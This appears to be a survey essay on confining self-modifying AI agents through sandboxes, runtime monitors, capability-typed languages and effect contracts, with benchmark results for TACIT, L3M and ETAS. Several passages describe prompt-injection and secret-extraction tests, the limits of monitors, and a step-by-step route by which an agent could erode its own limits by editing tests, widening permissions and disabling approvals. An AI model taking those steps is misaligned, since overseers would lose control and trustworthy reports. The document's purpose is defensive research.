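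WebAssembly restricts where a program can jump, which makes the code easy to check. Its instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it. Before a program runs, a validator reads the code once, tracking the types on the stack to confirm that each instruction will find the right number and types of values there. Each block or loop states in advance what its branches must leave on the stack, so the validator can check a branch as soon as it reaches it. If programs could jump anywhere, the validator might come across a jump back into code it had already checked, with different values on the stack, and have to check that code again. Haas and colleagues add that the restriction makes the code easier for people to read.

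*Validation Algorithm*, an appendix to the WebAssembly specification, describes its algorithm as "sound and complete". This is consistent with Rice's theorem because validity depends only on a program's text. The validator rejects an instruction with inputs of the wrong type even if the program would never reach it.

### Sandboxing code that rewrites itself

Software fault isolation originally required fixed code. The verifier checked a program once, and the program could not change afterwards because its writes were confined to its data region. This ruled out just-in-time compilers. In *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011) removed this limitation from Native Client by adding three functions to its gateway to create, modify and delete code.

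A compiler inside the sandbox writes new instructions into its data region, where they can't run, and asks the gateway to install them. The gateway then takes five steps:

1. It checks that the destination is in the code region and at the start of a chunk.
2. It copies the new code into private memory, so that the program can't alter it during the check.
3. It runs the usual verifier on the copy.
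4. It confirms that no other code occupies the destination, and reserves it.
5. It copies the verified code there.

The second step guards against a program that shows the gateway harmless code and then runs something else. The gateway installs exactly the bytes it has verified, and the program has no other way to change its code.

The rules for modifying existing code are stricter. The new instructions must pass the verifier, take up the same space as the old ones, and begin and end at the same points. They must also leave all the masking in place. These limits resemble von Neumann's address-only rule of 1945. For a larger change, the program must delete a whole section of code and create a new one. The gateway lets it reuse the space only when no part of the program can still be running there.

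Ansel and colleagues adapted two large systems to this sandbox: V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Mono, which runs C#. They had to add or change between 0.6% and 2.6% of the lines of code. The table shows each system's average slowdown on a set of benchmarks, compared with its unsandboxed version.

| System and benchmarks | 32-bit version | 64-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Mono, scientific calculations | 2% | 21% |
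| V8, its own benchmarks | 28% | 51% |
| V8, small JavaScript tests | 32% | 60% |

The largest slowdown was 196%, on the cryptography tests in the last row. Ansel and colleagues attribute it mainly to a shortcut they took when adapting the 64-bit version of V8.

Most of the slowdown came from confining the code with masking instructions and filler between chunks. Checking modifications accounted for far less, an estimated 2% in the 32-bit version and 5% in the 64-bit version on V8's own benchmarks.

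Banning self-modification would have slowed V8 much more than the sandbox did. V8 records where to find an object's data directly in its machine code, and rewrites that code as the program runs. When the researchers turned this feature off in the 32-bit version, without any sandbox, V8 ran about 12 times slower. A few months later, V8's developers had a faster version, which, after some tuning, ran faster inside the sandbox than the old version had run outside it.

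These results weaken the third premise of the transfer argument, that self-rewriting agents are hard to analyse for the same reason as self-modifying code. Ansel and colleagues, unlike Myreen, didn't need a list of the instruction patterns that the compiler could write, because they set out to guarantee only that V8 stayed in its sandbox, not that it calculated the right answer. Whether self-modification makes a program hard to analyse therefore depends on which property one wants to guarantee.

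A developer could treat an agent's harness in the same way. If the harness runs in a sandbox that the agent can't alter, the limits on its file and network access hold however the agent rewrites the harness. They also hold after changes to the prompt or the weights, because they don't depend on what the model does. But an agent that can edit the harness can remove any rule that the harness itself enforces, such as a check that the user has approved a sign-in. The developer would have to put that check in the gateway instead.

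### What a monitor can enforce

A gateway can also consider a program's past actions. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce by observing each step of a program and stopping it before a step that would break the rule. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop it when it next tries to send a message.

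Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that some bad event never happens, such as "the program never writes outside this folder." A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert their own can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

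A monitor of Schneider's kind can't guarantee that a useful result arrives. If the rule is that an agent must eventually deliver a report, the monitor can never detect a violation, because the agent might still deliver one later. The developer could instead require a report within 1,000 steps, and the monitor could enforce that limit by stopping the agent when it reached it, but there would still be no report. The monitor can't enforce a one-hour limit even this way, because time passes whether or not the agent is running.

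A monitor also can't exactly enforce the rule that an agent must not reveal a secret. Suppose an agent that knows a password answers "no" to a harmless-looking question. The answer reveals something about the password only if the agent would have answered "yes" had the password been different, and the monitor can't tell that from a single run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

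Honesty, which Schneider doesn't discuss, raises a different problem because the monitor may be unable to recognise a violation. "Never gives a dishonest answer" does describe a bad event that must not happen. But two agents could read the same files, run the same commands and report that a program has no bugs, even though one of them had seen signs of a bug. The monitor couldn't tell them apart because it doesn't observe how each model arrived at its answer.

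Even for rules it can enforce, the monitor must see every relevant action and be protected from interference by the program. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the rule has to cover them all. Sandboxes sometimes fail in practice. The Greek news site Newpost (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that AI agents left their test environments in 2026.

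A sandbox that works perfectly still lets through whatever its developer has permitted. Tan notes that people rarely want total isolation, because a confined program has to interact with other software to be useful. An agent that answers a company's email needs access to the mailbox, and with that access it can send a customer the wrong price. To prevent this, the developer would need finer permissions or a person who reads each message before it goes out.

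## Capability-safe languages

On most computers, a program may use whatever the person who started it may use. Security researchers call this ambient authority, where a program's authority is everything it can affect. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the example of Solitaire, which only has to draw in a window, respond to the player and save a score in one file, but could also delete all the player's files, search their email or send spam. Solitaire probably does none of this, but an attacker who exploited a bug in it could do all of it. An agent that runs under a user's account has the same authority, and so does every function it adds to its harness.

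A sandbox with a fixed list of permissions reduces a program's authority, but Miller points out that people often don't know in advance which permissions a program will need. A capability-safe language makes permissions much finer, because each function can affect only what its caller has passed to it.

### Copying a file in two styles

Miller compares two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names and finds the files itself. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the files and passes them to the program already open. A function can work in either style. This one receives names:

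```
copy(source, target):
    text = open(source).read()
    open(target).write(text)

copy("foo.txt", "bar.txt")
```

This one receives the files:

```
copy(source, target):
    target.write(source.read())

copy(folder.reader("foo.txt"), folder.writer("bar.txt"))
```

The first function must be able to open any file a caller might name, so it needs authority over all of them. The second receives one object that can only read foo.txt and another that can only write bar.txt. Each object is a capability, an unforgeable token that a program must hold to use a particular resource. If the language has no `open` function and no other way to access a file without a capability, the second function can't affect any other file.

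To find out what the first function might do, a reviewer has to read its code and the code of every function it calls. For the second function, the reviewer only has to read the line that calls it. An agent could rewrite the second function in any way the language allows, and the function could still only read foo.txt and write bar.txt. On Unix, `cat` still runs with all its user's authority, so passing it open files adds no protection unless that authority is also removed.

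A function can also pass on less authority than it has. For example, it might wrap a file in an object that can only append lines, or in one that forwards requests until the owner disables it. Programmers can write such wrappers as ordinary code, without changing the language or the operating system.

### What the language has to leave out

Several common language features would let the second `copy` function reach beyond the two files.

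| Feature | What `copy` could do with it |
|---|---|
| Forged references | Turn a guessed number into the memory address of another file object |
| Unchecked casts | Treat the object for reading as one that can also write |
| Reflection | Look inside either object for the folder it came from |
| Global access to resources | Call `open`, or use a capability that another function left in a global variable |

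A capability-safe language can keep unlimited loops and recursion, so its programs can compute everything that programs in a general-purpose language can. It restricts authority rather than computation, whereas eBPF restricts both. Rice's theorem still applies to what these programs compute, but every program stays within the authority it was given. An agent could write an interpreter for a language it invented, and programs in that language would have only the interpreter's capabilities.

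### From E to Scala

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Several operating systems, such as KeyKOS and seL4, use capabilities. In 1997 Mark Miller and colleagues at Electric Communities created E, a language in which ordinary object references are capabilities. A program in E can affect something outside itself only by sending messages to objects it has references to. Miller's thesis describes how E uses cryptography to protect references between computers that don't trust each other, and presents CapDesk, a desktop written in E and designed to be safe from viruses.

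Miller observed that existing languages already pass references in the style of `cat`, so making them capability-safe mostly means removing features. Joe-E, a subset of Java from 2004, removed global variables that can change and the standard way to open any file by name. Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori also used objects as capabilities. In *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, Duffy (2015) describes Midori's design and warns that it differs from the "capabilities" in Linux and Android, which divide a process's permissions more finely but are closer to ambient authority.

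E enforces its rules as a program runs. It has no types from which a caller could learn, before running a function, which capabilities the function holds. Scala 3, a general-purpose language related to Java, can record these capabilities in a function's type. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this feature to control AI agents with TACIT ("Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types"), a system from the Swiss university EPFL.

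An agent that uses TACIT writes a short Scala program instead of calling its tools one at a time. TACIT runs the program only if the Scala compiler accepts it, and the program can access files, run commands and use the network only through a library that TACIT provides.

### Capture sets and safe mode

A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala's capture checking, which is still experimental, adds a capture set, a list of the capabilities that the value may use. Suppose `f` is a capability for a file, and a program defines this function:

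```
val log = (msg: String) => f.write(msg)
```

The compiler infers the function's type as `String ->{f} Unit`, which means that it takes a string, returns no useful value, and may use `f`. A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, send a message or have any other effect that capabilities control.

Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. A TACIT program requests access to a folder for one block of code, and the access ends with the block. If the block tries to return a function that reads the folder later, the compiler rejects the program, because that function's capture set would have to include a capability that exists only inside the block. In one benchmark run, the compiler rejected an agent's program that tried to return a list of file objects this way. An agent can reuse functions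 from earlier programs in the same session, but it can't carry over its access to a folder.

*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same check to programs with gaps that a model fills with code. The model can call a tool only if the capability for it is available at that point in the program.

Full Scala contains features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability. Agents therefore have to write in a subset called safe mode, which has six restrictions:

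1. **No unchecked casts or pattern matches.** Either could relabel a function that uses `f` as a pure one.
2. **No features from the `caps.unsafe` module.** These let a program use a capability without the compiler tracking it.
3. **No `@unchecked` annotations.** They tell the compiler to skip a check.
4. **No reflection while the program runs.**
5. **Full tracking.** The compiler has to check capture sets, track every change to stored data, and know which values might be missing.
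6. **No global objects or functions unless they are safe themselves.** This excludes the standard functions for printing and for opening files.

None of these restrictions limits loops or recursion. Odersky and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data as a program runs. CaMeL restricts agents to a subset of Python in which they can't define functions.

Safe mode doesn't restrict computation, so it also can't guarantee that a program will stop. TACIT has an optional time limit, but a program that only calculates may keep running in the background after the limit has passed, according to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's later documentation.

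### Secrets an agent can use but not read

Many agents rely on a model that runs on another company's servers. Whatever the agent's program prints goes into the model's next prompt, and so to that company. TACIT lets the program work with secret files without revealing their contents. The library returns the contents inside a wrapper called Classified, which the program can't open. The program can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies it to the contents and returns the result in another wrapper.

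The compiler accepts this line, which converts a secret to capital letters:

```
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)
```

It rejects this one, which would write the secret to the file `f`:

```
secret.map(s => f.write(s))
```

The second function has `f` in its capture set, so it isn't pure. The rule is incomplete as a gate because the compiler would also reject a function that wrote only the word "done" to `f`, which would reveal nothing.

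Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox would miss this kind of leak if the agent is allowed to both read the file and contact the model. Schneider's monitor, which observes only one run, has a similar problem. The compiler avoids this problem by checking the program's text, which covers every possible run.

The agent can also send wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one running on the user's own computer. That model could summarise a secret contract, for example, and the summary would come back wrapped. If the program then prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

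### Did it prevent leaks?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarising a confidential incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections, which are new instructions planted in something the agent reads. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator in an emergency. Each agent did every task with and without the Classified wrapper.

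| Model | Tasks | Leaks with wrapper | Leaks without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Without the wrapper, safety depended on the model, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in response to most of the malicious requests. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. However, the attacks tried to persuade the model to reveal secrets, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that searches for mistakes in the compiler.

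The wrapper didn't stop the agents from doing legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% of the 120 legitimate trials with the wrapper and 83% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90% with it and 88% without it. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's gain partly reflects their set-up. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

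A second experiment compared agents that wrote Scala programs for TACIT with agents that called tools in the usual way. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from SWE-bench Lite.

| Benchmark | Model | Success with ordinary tool calls | Success with TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
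| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains in customer service to clearly structured results and helpful compiler error messages. Agents had to correct and resubmit between 0.3% and 8% of their customer service programs, depending on the model and the type of service.

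These figures give some support to the transfer argument's fourth premise, that developers can enforce a restriction without sacrificing too much, but they don't measure the sacrifice directly because the researchers didn't compare safe mode with unrestricted Scala. The customer-service tasks also made little use of capabilities, since an operation such as cancelling a reservation needs only a reservation number. SWE-bench Lite is a better test because agents had to use capabilities for files and commands. Agents solved 125 of its 300 tasks with TACIT and 130 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both benchmarks, the agents wrote programs to complete tasks and didn't make lasting changes to their own harnesses.

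TACIT and CaMeL each faced 963 attacks with each of two models on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests. Neither system let any attack succeed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each let one through with o4-mini-high. In TACIT's case, an attacker had planted a recommendation in one of the hotel reviews that the agent quoted to the user. TACIT's rules allowed the agent to quote the reviews because they were public.

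Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's and CaMeL's success rates on legitimate tasks as comparable, but the rates differ widely for some combinations of model and task type. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1%.

### What still has to be trusted

TACIT's guarantees depend on a large trusted base, which includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled program, and TACIT's library. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode as a whole still needs such a proof. According to an earlier version of the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, the system enforced safe mode by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. This search can miss unsafe code that its designers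 didn't anticipate. The later version of the system can also use the compiler's own safe mode.

Some library code also has to break the rules of safe mode. *Safe Mode*, a page of Scala's official documentation, gives the example of a function that stores its earlier results to avoid recalculating them. Storing a result is an effect, but it is harmless if nobody outside the function can observe it. The programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then lets agents call it without checking it, so any mistake in it could void the guarantee. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* notes that agents can't use this mark themselves, because they could then declare their own code safe.

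Another example in Scala's documentation is a function that sends an email only after showing it to the user and asking for confirmation. Agents can call this function but not the underlying mail program. This helps only if the user reads each message carefully.

The agent must also have no other way to act. The TACIT documentation recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web access, since they bypass the compiler. If the agent can edit its own harness, the developer has to prevent it from changing this setting, the compiler or the library.

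### Misusing and choosing permissions

Even if all this code is correct, an agent can misuse the access it has received. For example, an agent allowed to write to a report can put false figures in it. According to the documentation, the Classified wrapper protects "confidentiality, not integrity", so by default an agent can overwrite a secret file with its own text. If that file lists the keys that can be used to log in to the computer, the agent could add one. The user can turn off writing to secret files. Odersky and colleagues also don't try to prevent timing leaks, which occur when a program takes longer to run for one secret than for another.

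The user also has to choose suitable outer limits on what a TACIT program can request, because the program itself names the folders, commands and websites it will use. The later version limits folder access by default to the folder in which TACIT is running. It has no such default for the network, so an agent can name any site unless the user lists permitted ones.

Commands are particularly hard to limit. An agent that can run Python can write a script that bypasses the capability system. Odersky and colleagues warn against permitting this, yet an example in their library requests permission to run Python. The sample settings in the later documentation permit `make`, a build tool that can run any command an agent writes into its input file.

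Permissions can also be too narrow. VirtusLab points out that agents are useful because they can read and understand emails, files and web pages, so they become much less useful if the user classifies too many of these.

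## Agents that write their own tools under fixed permissions

TACIT's agents wrote programs only for the task at hand. Two systems from autumn 2026 let an agent keep what it writes. L3M, from Amazon, turns an agent's programs into lasting tools. ETAS, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lets an agent rewrite most of its own harness. Both require the agent to write in a restricted language, and a compiler checks the new code against limits the agent can't change.

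### From a file to a tool

Suppose an agent without a shell has to collect the "TODO" comments that programmers often use to mark unfinished work in a large project. The model requests and reads the files one at a time, so every file requires model calls and takes up space in the prompt. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the agent writes the search once, as a program, and the model then reads only a summary of the results.

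The agent writes this program in Lean, a language in which people can also state theorems and have a computer check the proofs. L3M is also written in Lean. The agent saves the program as `todos.lean` in a folder of its own, which requires no special permission. The next time the agent starts, L3M checks the file in three ways. If the file passes, the model can use a tool called `Program_todos`.

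L3M begins with a check that Eisenach and colleagues call the seal. The file must be a single term, meaning one expression that has a value. It can't contain compiler options, local recursion or tactics, which are commands that build a proof while the file is compiling. L3M checks this before compiling because compiling Lean code can run code, and rejecting the file afterwards would not undo the effects. During compilation, the program can use only a reduced vocabulary, with no way to create a capability or call the operating system directly. L3M also rejects a program that relies on unsafe functions, functions that Lean has not confirmed will stop, or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

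These rules bring the language close to the total languages described earlier. The TODO counter can't define its own loop, but it can use a library function that applies the same step to every file in a list. However, Eisenach and colleagues make no guarantees about running time, and L3M is not meant to stop programs that tie up the computer.

L3M then checks the program's type, which states the effects that the program can request. L3M sorts effects into classes, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and makes eleven of these classes available to programs. Each program has to list the ones it uses in its "footprint". In simplified form, the TODO counter looks like this:

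```
description:  count the TODO comments under src/
footprint:    FsReadEffects
run:          read each file under src/, find the comments,
              return a summary
```

`FsReadEffects` is the class for reading files. If the agent later changed the last part to send the summary to a website, the program would compile only if the agent also added the network class to the footprint. A person can therefore find the limit of what the tool can affect by reading one line.

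Finally, L3M compares the footprint with the permissions the agent already holds. Each agent has a grant, a record of its permissions that the agent can't edit. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability for each kind of permission in the grant. The capability for reading files also specifies which folders the agent can read. Every agent can read its own files, so the TODO counter passes. If the agent's grant doesn't include network access, L3M won't offer the model a tool that fetches web pages, even if the tool compiles.

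When the counter runs, it receives capabilities that the agent already had. It can't call the model or open a shell. A program can start other agents only if the agent that wrote it could, and the new agents' authority must fit within that agent's grant. L3M also uses the footprint to determine which tools need review before each call. By default, it reviews calls whose effects it can neither undo nor confine in advance. The counter only reads files, so it runs without review.

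### More tools, same authority

Eisenach and colleagues summarise their rule as "Capability grows; authority does not." Here "capability" has its everyday meaning of what an agent can do, rather than the token a program holds. An agent that has written the TODO counter can search a project with fewer model calls, but it can't affect anything it couldn't affect before.

The rule is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the model, for example through a prompt injection. A hijacked model can write any tool, but the tool will still be limited to the agent's grant. As with TACIT, the agent can still misuse the access it has. For example, it could publish private source code if its grant covers both the code and the whole internet.

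*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) follows the same principle without a restricted language. Agents write tools in TypeScript, a general-purpose language, and the system checks each operation when a tool requests it. In 33 test tasks, the system let through no unauthorised effects and refused no permitted ones. L3M's approach also lets a reviewer see a tool's limits before the tool runs.

An agent can also use a tool to protect itself from instructions hidden in text written by others. Suppose it sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. It calls a program that fetches a report and starts a helper agent to read it, instead of reading it directly. The helper has no access to the project or the network. The program asks the helper whether the report describes a particular fault, and turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Hidden instructions may hijack the helper and make the answer wrong,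 but they can only change which of the three words the main agent receives.

L3M also models its permissions on W^X, the rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both. No agent should be able both to write something dangerous and to authorise running it. For example, an agent can edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it. L3M stores the approval with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the Makefile and the scripts it calls. If the agent changes any of these files, the hash no longer matches, and L3M refuses to run the Makefile until a person approves it again.

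Developers can divide the work between agents in the same way, with one that writes and compiles a program and another that can run it but not alter it. Compiling can also run code, so the first agent still needs a sandbox. The TODO counter doesn't follow this pattern, since the same agent writes and runs it. L3M uses automatic checks instead of a person's approval.

### Which guarantees L3M proves

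Lean checks L3M's theorems against the code that runs, so the proofs don't rely on a simplified model that might behave differently from the real program. But each theorem covers only one check, and Eisenach and colleagues separate what they have proved from what they only argue.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | Proof about the path's text, plus a run-time check for links that lead elsewhere |
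| L3M creates capabilities only for authority in the grant | Proof |
| An agent can't forge a capability | Automatic inspection of the code at every build, but no proof |
| A tool program uses only permitted functions | Proof for the functions it names directly |
| A malicious program can't harm the computer while L3M loads it | Argument and tests |
| The separate checks together confine the whole system | Argument |

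The gap in the fifth row matters most for self-extension, because an agent that writes its own tools controls the text that L3M loads, and no theorem covers the whole loading process. L3M's trusted base also includes the Lean compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, and programs such as Git.

Proof also requires precise claims. In L3M, agents can create other agents, forming a tree. Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample to the seemingly obvious claim that no agent in the tree could have more authority than the one at the top. An agent passes on access to its own branches of the project, which the top agent's grant doesn't list. The researchers proved a weaker statement that allows for this but doesn't cover authority that a person adds later.

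No theorem concerns whether a tool is useful or its answers are right. A TODO counter that always returned 0 would pass every check.

### L3M on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work agents could do under these limits on 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. They compared L3M with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran with its permission checks turned off. Every agent used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task, with a 75-minute limit.

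| Harness | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or tool programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 million |

Without a shell, an L3M agent has only tools whose effects L3M can undo or confine in advance. Agents could still solve about two thirds as many tasks as they could with a shell, which Eisenach and colleagues find promising. The number of successful attempts fell more sharply, from 34 to 18.

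The agents' own tool programs recovered little of this loss. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task out of 37. Five of the 18 successful attempts used a tool program. Successful attempts took more model calls on average when programs were available, although the averages cover different sets of tasks. The researchers had not adjusted the prompt to encourage agents to write programs, so a better prompt might increase the benefit.

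L3M with a shell also did much worse than Claude Code. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to a new harness that they haven't yet tuned. However, Claude Code's shell could reach the internet, which L3M's standard shell can't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the restrictions from that of poor tuning.

In another test, a second model reviewed each shell command before it ran. The agents solved about as many tasks as they did without review but made roughly 85% more model calls. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands. L3M would normally refer those commands to a person.

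None of these runs measured self-improvement over time. Eisenach and colleagues describe how an agent could compare versions of its tools and keep the better ones, but they report no measured gain from doing so.

### Effect bounds and ordering rules in ETAS

A list of permitted effects can't express some rules people want, such as that an agent may change files only if it asks first. In one bug report about the coding agent Goose, a user had required approval for sensitive tools, but a helper agent started by the main agent ran one without asking. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *ETAS* as a reason to build rules about the order of actions into a programming language.

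In ETAS, each part of a harness declares an effect bound, a list of the operations it may request from the outside world. It can also declare rules about their order. This example, in simplified notation, applies a patch, which is a set of changes to a program's files:

```
rule AskFirst: ask_user before change_files

apply(patch)
    may request:  ask_user, change_files
    must follow:  AskFirst

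    if ask_user(patch) returns yes:
        change_files(patch)
```

The compiler turns the rule into a finite-state machine with three states: the program has not asked yet, it has asked, or it has broken the rule. It then works out the orders in which `apply` and anything it calls could make requests, and which states those orders lead to.

| Possible orders of requests | Compiler's decision |
|---|---|
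| Ask and stop, or ask and then change files | Accept |
| Change files and then ask | Reject |
| Either order, depending on a condition | Accept, but monitor the program and stop it if it is about to change files before asking |

The monitor in the last row is the kind Schneider analysed. The compiler adds it only when checking the code in advance is inconclusive.

The ordering rule `AskFirst` requires the program to ask before it changes files, but doesn't require the user to agree. If an agent removed the "if" that checks the answer, the program would change the files even when the user refused, and the compiler would still accept it because it asks first. Asking once also satisfies the rule for any number of later changes. In ETAS, the host, a trusted program that carries out the requests, has to check separately that the user agreed to each patch.

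ETAS applies the same rules during testing. Developers often test a harness with a dummy operation that reports success without changing any files. In most languages that track effects, using the dummy removes the file change from the program's list of effects. ETAS still records the requested change, so a program that would change files without requesting approval fails the check even in a dry run.

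Tan, Wang and colleagues proved that programs in a small core of ETAS obey their effect bounds and ordering rules, as long as every outside action passes through the system. Their tests of the real compiler were limited. On one set of six short programs, the compiler accepted the two correct ones and rejected the four faulty ones.

### Five rounds of revision

ETAS lets a self-improving agent revise its prompt, its choice of tools, and the code that processes the tools' results, but not its contract. The contract fixes the types of the inputs and outputs, the effect bound, the ordering rules, and the outside services that the agent may use. Before a revision runs, the compiler checks the revision and any other code it depends on against the contract. If the revision fails the check, the compiler reports where and why, which can help the agent repair it. A benchmark then measures how well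 the accepted revision performs.

Tan, Wang and colleagues tried this with two agents, one that answers questions about financial reports and one about patents. Each went through five revisions.

| | Financial agent | Patent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 256 | 50 |
| Correct answers before revision | 69.9% | 30% |
| Correct answers after five revisions | 78.9% | 72% |
| Characters of code before revision | 582 | 770 |
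| Characters of code after five revisions | 4,234 | 18,449 |

The financial agent improved most on questions whose answer is a phrase in the report, from 39.1% to 54.7%. The patent agent had plenty of room to improve because it started at between 0% and 10% on the three question types that made up 30 of its 50 questions. The code that calls the model stayed the same in both agents, and the growth came from prompts, code for reading data, and steps for working out an answer.

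The patent agent's code became 24 times as long. This doesn't weaken the guarantees in the contract, because the compiler checks all of the code. But anyone who wants to know something the contract doesn't cover, such as why the agent gives a certain answer, has much more code to read.

Tan, Wang and colleagues report no separate set of questions for testing the final versions, so the higher scores may overstate how well the agents would do on new questions. *RRSI* (2026), a study of harnesses that improve over several rounds, warns that repeated use of the same tasks can produce gains that come from fitting the benchmark rather than from real progress.

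The researchers also compared each agent only with its own earlier versions, not with an agent that could edit its harness freely, and they don't report how many revisions the compiler rejected. The results show that an agent can raise its score while obeying a fixed contract, but an unrestricted agent might have done better, worse or about the same. The fourth premise of the transfer argument depends on how much performance the restriction sacrifices, if any, and this remains unmeasured.

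### How one could measure the cost

Two other studies from November 2026 did compare narrow and broad permission to edit a harness. In *HookEvo*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had three models improve the harness of a smaller model, which then attempted household, database, shopping and command-line tasks. In some runs, each proposal could change only written instructions, while in others it could replace one component or change several connected parts at once. The table gives the smaller model's average success rate.

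| Model proposing the edits | Instructions only | One component | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.9% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.7% | 36.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38.0% | 41.0% | 64.0% |

The narrow limits reduced the performance of Sol, the strongest model, the most. The three models scored almost the same when they could change only instructions, but Sol was about 20 points ahead with the broadest permission. Much of its gain came from the household tasks, where its success rate rose from 27% to 95%. Without them, Sol's average gain from the broadest permission falls from 26 points to 12.

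In Sol's harness for the household tasks, one part recorded what the agent was carrying, and another used this record to stop the agent from leaving before it had picked up the object it needed. Neither part would have helped alone, so a gate that tested them one at a time might have rejected both. Shah and Kathrotia, by contrast, had better results when their agent edited one module at a time.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, let agents revise their own harness while trying to speed up software. On 14 tasks, agents that could edit only certain parts of the harness made the software 1.35 times as fast, compared with 1.58 times for agents that could edit all of it.

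These experiments restricted which parts of a harness could change, whereas L3M and ETAS restrict what the new code can do. Keeping a record of what an agent is carrying requires no new authority, so a contract like those in ETAS could allow Sol's connected changes. Such a contract might therefore limit improvement much less than these figures suggest. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks and number of revisions, with and without the contract, and test the results on new tasks.

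### Contracts outside the agent's reach

A compiler that checks code against a contract shows only that the two agree, so an agent that can edit both can always pass the check by weakening the contract. Eisenach and colleagues point out that this also applies to L3M, where a change that makes one of its theorems false won't compile, but may if it also rewrites the theorem. They recommend that someone other than the agent hold the specification and the tests, under a separate grant.

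Gertler and colleagues show how an agent could remove its own limits in small steps, which they call "progressive envelope degradation". It might edit a test so that incomplete work passes, give a new tool permission to write files, and then turn off the approval that the tool required. Each change may look minor, and a gate that compares each version only with the previous one might accept all three, even though together they give the agent more authority and less supervision.

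A fixed contract in ETAS would block two of these steps, even if the agent approached them gradually. Writing files would exceed the effect bound unless the contract already allowed it, and writing without asking would break the ordering rule. The contract wouldn't protect the test, because it covers effects and not the quality of the work, so the developer would have to put the tests out of the agent's reach separately.

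Developers who give agents much more freedom also keep some parts fixed. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent can edit its harness but can only read the program that checks its work, the records of its runs and the settings of its model. Otherwise, it could raise its score by disabling the checker or switching to a stronger model. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite even the procedure they use to improve themselves, but not the evaluator or the tasks.

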